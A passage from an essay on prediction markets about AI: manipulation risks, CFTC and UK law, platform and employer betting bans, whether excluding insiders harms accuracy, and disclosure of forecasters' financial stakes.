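Influence can be a stronger motive than prizes, because many of these forecasts are meant to guide decisions. Someone who wants governments to worry about AI, or to stop worrying, might care more about moving the published forecast than about her score. A question about when AGI will arrive may stay open for decades, and she loses no points for a false answer until it resolves. A single account has little influence on a site that publishes the median forecast, since even an absurd number counts only once. A group can do more, as the coordinated answers in the replication contest showed.

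Metaculus's guidelines for question writers rule out asking when a particular person will die, which avoids the most disturbing case of a forecaster with a stake in the outcome. The site also has a category of "self-resolving" questions, whose answers depend at least partly on what users forecast, so everyone who takes part can affect the result. A comment under *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* reports at least one case of manipulation among these questions. Settling such a question on the forecast at a randomly chosen past moment would make last-minute manipulation useless, though a group that kept up its false forecasts for weeks could still succeed.

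## Who should be kept from betting, and who enforces it?

However carefully a question is written, an engineer can still bet on a launch that she can delay. Exchanges, regulators and employers therefore also try to bar some people from certain markets, or to ban some contracts entirely. In the United States, the exchanges do most of this work, under CFTC supervision.

### What US law requires

An exchange registered with the CFTC may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation", according to a CFTC notice in the Federal Register (2026). It must also watch trading for signs of manipulation and limit the size of positions where necessary. Taken literally, the listing rule would seem to bar a contract on a launch date that one executive can change, but the exchange itself judges whether a contract meets the rule. It certifies that the contract complies with the law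 and can list it as little as one business day later.

Macey and Enriques report that exchanges listed about 220 event contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. The May figure is roughly 260 a day, far too many for a regulator to examine closely. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that officials with ties to the industry have shrunk the CFTC's workforce.

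The CFTC has not settled on a test either. In the notice, it asked the public how to decide whether an event contract is "readily susceptible to manipulation", and whether the procedures for settling disputes over credit default swaps would be a helpful precedent. They might be, although members of the committee that settles those swaps may have a financial stake in its decisions.

CFTC Staff Advisory 26-08, from March 2026, comes closest to a test. It warns about contracts that depend on one person or a small group, and its examples include injuries to individual players, unsportsmanlike conduct and physical altercations, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets*. CFTC staff want exchanges to discuss such contracts with them early. They also expect exchanges to monitor trading in real time and discipline offenders, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance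 and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. But the advisory is guidance and doesn't ban any contract.

The main rule on traders' conduct is the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which forbids any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with a contract on a registered exchange. Macey and Enriques explain that it follows the stock market's rule on insider trading. A trader breaks it by using confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted him with it, but it is legal to bet while merely knowing more than the person on the other side.

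In April 2026, federal prosecutors brought the first criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market, alleging that an Army master sergeant used classified information about a covert operation to make more than $409,000. A few weeks earlier, in a speech that CFTC chairman Selig (2026) attached to his testimony to Congress, the agency's enforcement director had called it a "myth" that insider trading law doesn't apply to these markets. The title of an article by de Silva (2026), *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, states the opposite view.

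Rule 180.1 suits leaks better than outcome manipulation. An engineer who secretly delays a launch to win a No bet deceives her employer, and someone who buys fake votes deceives the leaderboard's operator, so prosecutors could probably charge either with fraud. A founder with the authority to choose the launch date is harder to charge. If his board lets him bet, he breaches no duty to the company. The CFTC could accuse him of manipulating the contract's price, but it would generally have to prove that the price was artificial, and the contract pays $1 because the model really came out.

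British gambling law deals with interference more directly. The Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating at gambling a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, and cheating can include interfering with the event people are betting on. The founder's authority over the date might not protect him, though a court would have to decide whether a business decision counts as interference.

### The rules of late 2026

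On December 4, 2026, the CFTC published a new procedure for blocking event contracts that are contrary to the public interest. The agency will weigh a contract's usefulness against risks including manipulation and the misuse of confidential information, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

This procedure covers only contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, plus any similar activity the CFTC adds later, so it normally wouldn't apply to a contract on an AI launch or leaderboard. It is also slow. A review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last 90 days, and a contract on the best AI model this month would settle long before then.

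If the CFTC has issued no order by the deadline, the exchange can keep the contract. Shaw objected to this in September, while the rule was still a proposal. He argued that it treats a failure to review a contract as approval, which would make it harder for a future Commission to change course.

A less prominent rule may do more for AI contracts. From January 29, 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities and report event contracts under the system used for futures, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. This should make it easier to notice when one person trades through several accounts, but not when a friend trades for her.

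The CFTC claims exclusive authority over these markets, but states such as Nevada and Arizona are challenging that claim, Morrison Foerster reports. In October 2026 the agency proposed writing the claim into its rules, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. It has also started to check how exchanges use their freedom to list contracts. EconoTimes reported in November that the CFTC was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of proposed contracts.

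### What the platforms forbid

The platforms' own rules go further than the law. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome. The last ban matters most for AI contracts because it doesn't depend on what a trader knows. It would cover the founder who picks the launch date with his board's approval.

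A betting ban also needs a threshold for how much influence a person has over the outcome. Anyone who votes on Arena has a little influence over its ranking, and a platform could hardly ban them all.

Both Kalshi and Polymarket now bar people from trading contracts tied to their employers, according to Macey and Enriques. This rule is easier to enforce than one based on what a trader knows or can influence, because an exchange can more easily find out where someone works. But it doesn't cover contractors, investors or the staff of rival labs. For example, an OpenAI engineer who bets against Anthropic in a leaderboard contract may be able to help OpenAI take first place.

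Kalshi's early disciplinary cases show why a platform needs rules on both information and influence. In February 2026 it announced that it had fined a user who traded on inside information from his work for the YouTube star MrBeast. This was a straightforward leak, because the information belonged to his employer. In another case, a candidate for governor of California bet on his own candidacy. A candidate's plans are largely his own to reveal, so it is hard to say whose trust he betrayed, but he could change the outcome by staying in or leaving the race.

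Kalshi's own enforcement team resolved the cases that the CFTC discussed in an advisory that month, Dechert notes. The CFTC said two traders had "potentially" violated Rule 180.1. It also reminded exchanges that they have an independent duty to keep records, watch trading and enforce their rules, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* (2026).

In March Kalshi announced that it would block politicians, athletes and other relevant people from certain markets before they could trade. It can find their names in public lists. Most people who can delay an AI launch are not on any public list, so the labs would have to supply their names. The labs might hesitate to hand over their staff's personal details, and even then the block would not stop an employee's husband from betting.

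Kalshi at least knows who its customers are, because the CFTC requires it to check. A Kalshi employee told Bloomberg Law that about 200 internal investigations into insider trading were pending, and that software can easily flag someone who wins "way more often than they theoretically should" (*Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*, 2026). This works against repeat cheats, but it would probably miss an engineer who delays a launch to win a single bet.

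He also called corporate insider trading "exceedingly rare if it happens at all". Contracts on companies and financial markets make up about 1% of Kalshi's trading volume, so few cases should appear even if cheating were as common there as elsewhere.

Polymarket's broader rule is harder to enforce. Its main platform is offshore and, according to Roberts, outside US and state law for now. Anyone can see how a wallet trades, but Macey and Enriques point out that the blockchain doesn't show who owns the wallet, where the owner got her information or whether she broke a promise by using it. Polymarket's new US operation is regulated by the CFTC, so it will have to identify its traders.

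A fine or a ban may not deter someone who plans only one bet. Suppose an employee expects to gain $20,000 by delaying a launch and thinks she has a 10% chance of getting caught. The plan is unprofitable on average only if the penalty exceeds $200,000. Santos gave up his profit and paid a fine of about the same amount, and a similar penalty would fall far short here. Losing a well-paid job and unvested shares in a lab might be enough, so her employer may have more power to deter her than the exchange.

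### What employers forbid

Company rules differ mainly in whether they cover all bets on the company or only those that use its secrets. In May 2026, the data storage company Seagate banned employees from "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject", and its new code of conduct names Polymarket and Kalshi. The construction firm Emcor banned prediction market trades that involve non-public information.

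To enforce its rule, Seagate only has to show that an employee placed a bet, while Emcor also has to show what the employee knew. An employee who places an honest bet using public information and is later tempted to interfere would have broken Seagate's rule by placing the bet, but arguably not Emcor's.

Most companies have neither. GoDaddy, which registers internet addresses, told Bloomberg Law that it had adopted a policy partly because existing insider trading laws do not govern these markets. The CFTC's enforcement director had called that idea a myth. Matthew Gehl, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, said that many existing policies could cover prediction markets if you "squint". Another lawyer, Scott Kimpel of Hunton Andrews Kurth, expected little change without a serious enforcement case. Prosecutors charged the Google engineer nine days after the article appeared.

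The known cases at AI companies all concern confidential information. OpenAI dismissed its employee for using it, and prosecutors accuse the Google engineer of doing the same. None of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appears to have published a rule against staff betting on outcomes they can influence. General conflict-of-interest rules might cover such bets, but employees who are unsure whether they do may decide in their own favour.

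A lab could copy Seagate's rule but would need to extend it beyond bets about the lab itself. Leaderboard contracts compare several companies, and a lab's release can decide a bet that names only its rivals. Banning employees from betting on any AI contract would be simpler, and few of them could reasonably object.

### Would a ban make the forecasts worse?

The people who can change an outcome often know the most about it, so banning them from betting may exclude the best forecasters along with the manipulators. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz examined internal markets at Google, Ford and a materials company they call Firm X. Some traders could affect the results they were betting on, such as whether a project they worked on would meet its deadline.

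The markets were still fairly accurate. Their mean squared error was as much as 25% lower than that of the companies' expert forecasts. A 25% reduction would bring an expert's typical error of 10 points down to about 8.7. Google's traders tended to be too optimistic about the company, but errors generally shrank as traders gained experience.

These results are more reassuring about accuracy than about interference, because a market can predict a result perfectly when its traders have fixed it, as Chakraborty and Das showed. The prizes were also too small to make sabotaging a project worthwhile, and an optimist who bet on her own project and then worked harder would have helped the company.

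Macey and Enriques would let people with lawful inside knowledge trade freely, but have exchanges and the CFTC refuse contracts on events that traders can control. They reason that a prediction market does not finance companies or hold people's savings, so its prices are the only useful thing it produces, and informed traders usually improve them. They estimate that all outstanding contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket's US platforms total less than $500 million. Policing traders as thoroughly as stock market regulators do would cost more than it was worth, while refusing a contract costs almost nothing.

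US law already keeps a few products off the exchanges. The CFTC notes that the legal definition of a commodity covers practically everything except onions and film box-office receipts. Congress banned trading in onion futures in 1958, after two traders cornered the market. Part of a legal definition in the Federal Register notice would suit Macey and Enriques, because it covers events "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". But the phrase only helps to define a type of commodity, and it was not written for a public market in which anyone who controls the event can become a party by buying a contract.

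Others would rather keep insiders out. Macey and Enriques count at least eight bills on the subject in the current Congress, two of which would ban federal officials and their staff from trading on confidential information. One argument for exclusion is that people stop offering good prices when they expect to lose to insiders. Macey and Enriques accept this, but think the platforms have enough reason to deal with it themselves.

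Their own evidence suggests that a market would lose little accuracy without insiders. A 2026 study they cite, by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, attributes much of the accuracy of prediction markets to skilled outsiders. Among 1.72 million accounts, the study identified 967 likely insiders, who accounted for about 0.2% of trading volume and took 1.3% of profits. The true number of insiders may be higher, because a search for strong track records can miss someone who had inside information only once.

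Insiders also don't always move the price much. Before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a trader put $38,533 into contracts on his removal at an average of 7.4 cents and made about $485,000. The price apparently barely reacted to the purchases, and the trader made so much because it stayed low. If the trader had inside knowledge, as many people suspect, the public learned almost nothing from it.

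Betting by insiders at an AI lab can also discourage them from reporting safety problems. Suppose the designer who saw the finished launch page buys 20,000 Yes contracts. On Thursday morning he hears that the model has failed a safety test and that nobody has told the executives. He never meant to interfere with the launch, but reporting the failure could now cost him $20,000.

In practice the two camps would treat lab employees much the same. Macey and Enriques would still enforce duties of confidence, and nearly everything an employee knows about an unreleased model is confidential. The people they would allow to bet are mostly outsiders, such as an analyst who spots a new model's name in public code, or a customer who tried the model without promising to keep it secret. There is little reason to ban either, since their trades make the price more accurate and they can't change the launch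 date.

The harder disagreement is over which contracts to refuse. Macey and Enriques would exclude contracts whose payoff depends on events that a trader can "materially influence". They describe this class as narrow, but for AI it could be wide. It would clearly include contracts on an executive's choice of words, probably those on launch dates, and perhaps every leaderboard contract, because a lab can change the ranking by releasing a model.

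The public would lose nothing valuable if exchanges refused bets on what an executive will say. Forecasts of launch dates are more useful, because customers plan around them and competitors and safety researchers want to know when to expect a stronger model. An exchange could keep launch-date contracts but set a low position limit and exclude the staff of every lab that can affect the result. If US exchanges refused these contracts, some of the betting would probably move to offshore platforms that know less about their customers.

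### What should forecasters and funders disclose?

None of these rules covers people who publish AI forecasts while owning shares in a lab. Banning them from forecasting would silence many of the best-informed people in the field, so the usual remedy is to have them disclose their holdings.

In finance, disclosure is often required. Analysts at American brokerage firms must state in their research reports whether they own shares in the company they are writing about. People outside those firms have more freedom, but they may not mislead others. In June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, over a scheme to manipulate share prices through the media. Prosecutors alleged that he had published recommendations while trading against them. Macey and Enriques stress that an analyst may bet against a company and publish an honest negative view of it, as long as he discloses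 the bet. They regard hiding a financial conflict to win people's trust as ordinary fraud, including in prediction markets.

AI forecasters mostly rely on custom to handle conflicts of interest. Aschenbrenner's readers could tell that he had a financial stake in his predictions because he gave his fund the same name as his essay. Epoch's readers learned about OpenAI's role in Epoch's benchmark only when the results came out. OpenAI's new conflict-of-interest rules apply to the organisations that assess its models, not to everyone who publishes a predicted date for AGI.

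A statement that "the author has investments in AI" would not help a reader much, because it leaves out how large they are and which forecasts would make them more valuable. A more useful disclosure might read:

> I own shares in one AI lab, worth about a third of my savings. They would probably rise if investors expected faster progress. I will not trade them for 30 days after publishing this forecast. My employer gets 40% of its income from a donor who has invested in that lab. I have no say over the lab's releases, and I hold no event contracts on AI.

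The promise not to trade matters because a shareholder who plans to sell next week only needs people to believe her forecast until then. The sentence about the donor matters because a forecaster who owns no shares might still hesitate to contradict the person who pays her salary. She could write that sentence only if funders told their grantees, and preferably the public, which labs their main donors have invested in and roughly how much. Organisations that test models would also need to disclose who paid for a test and who saw the answers beforehand.

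Readers may still struggle to tell which way a stake pushes a forecast. A lab's shareholder who warns that superintelligence is two years away might attract investors, or might prompt regulation that lowers the value of her shares. But it still helps to know about the stake. In the flu vaccine example, the other traders could allow for the company's interest because they knew its size, and the market became less reliable when they were unsure of it.

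Disclosure can also reduce an honest forecaster's influence. The managers who merely suspected manipulation ignored accurate prices, and readers may likewise dismiss a sound forecast once they learn that its author owns shares. Some forecasters will therefore prefer not to disclose their holdings unless they are required to.
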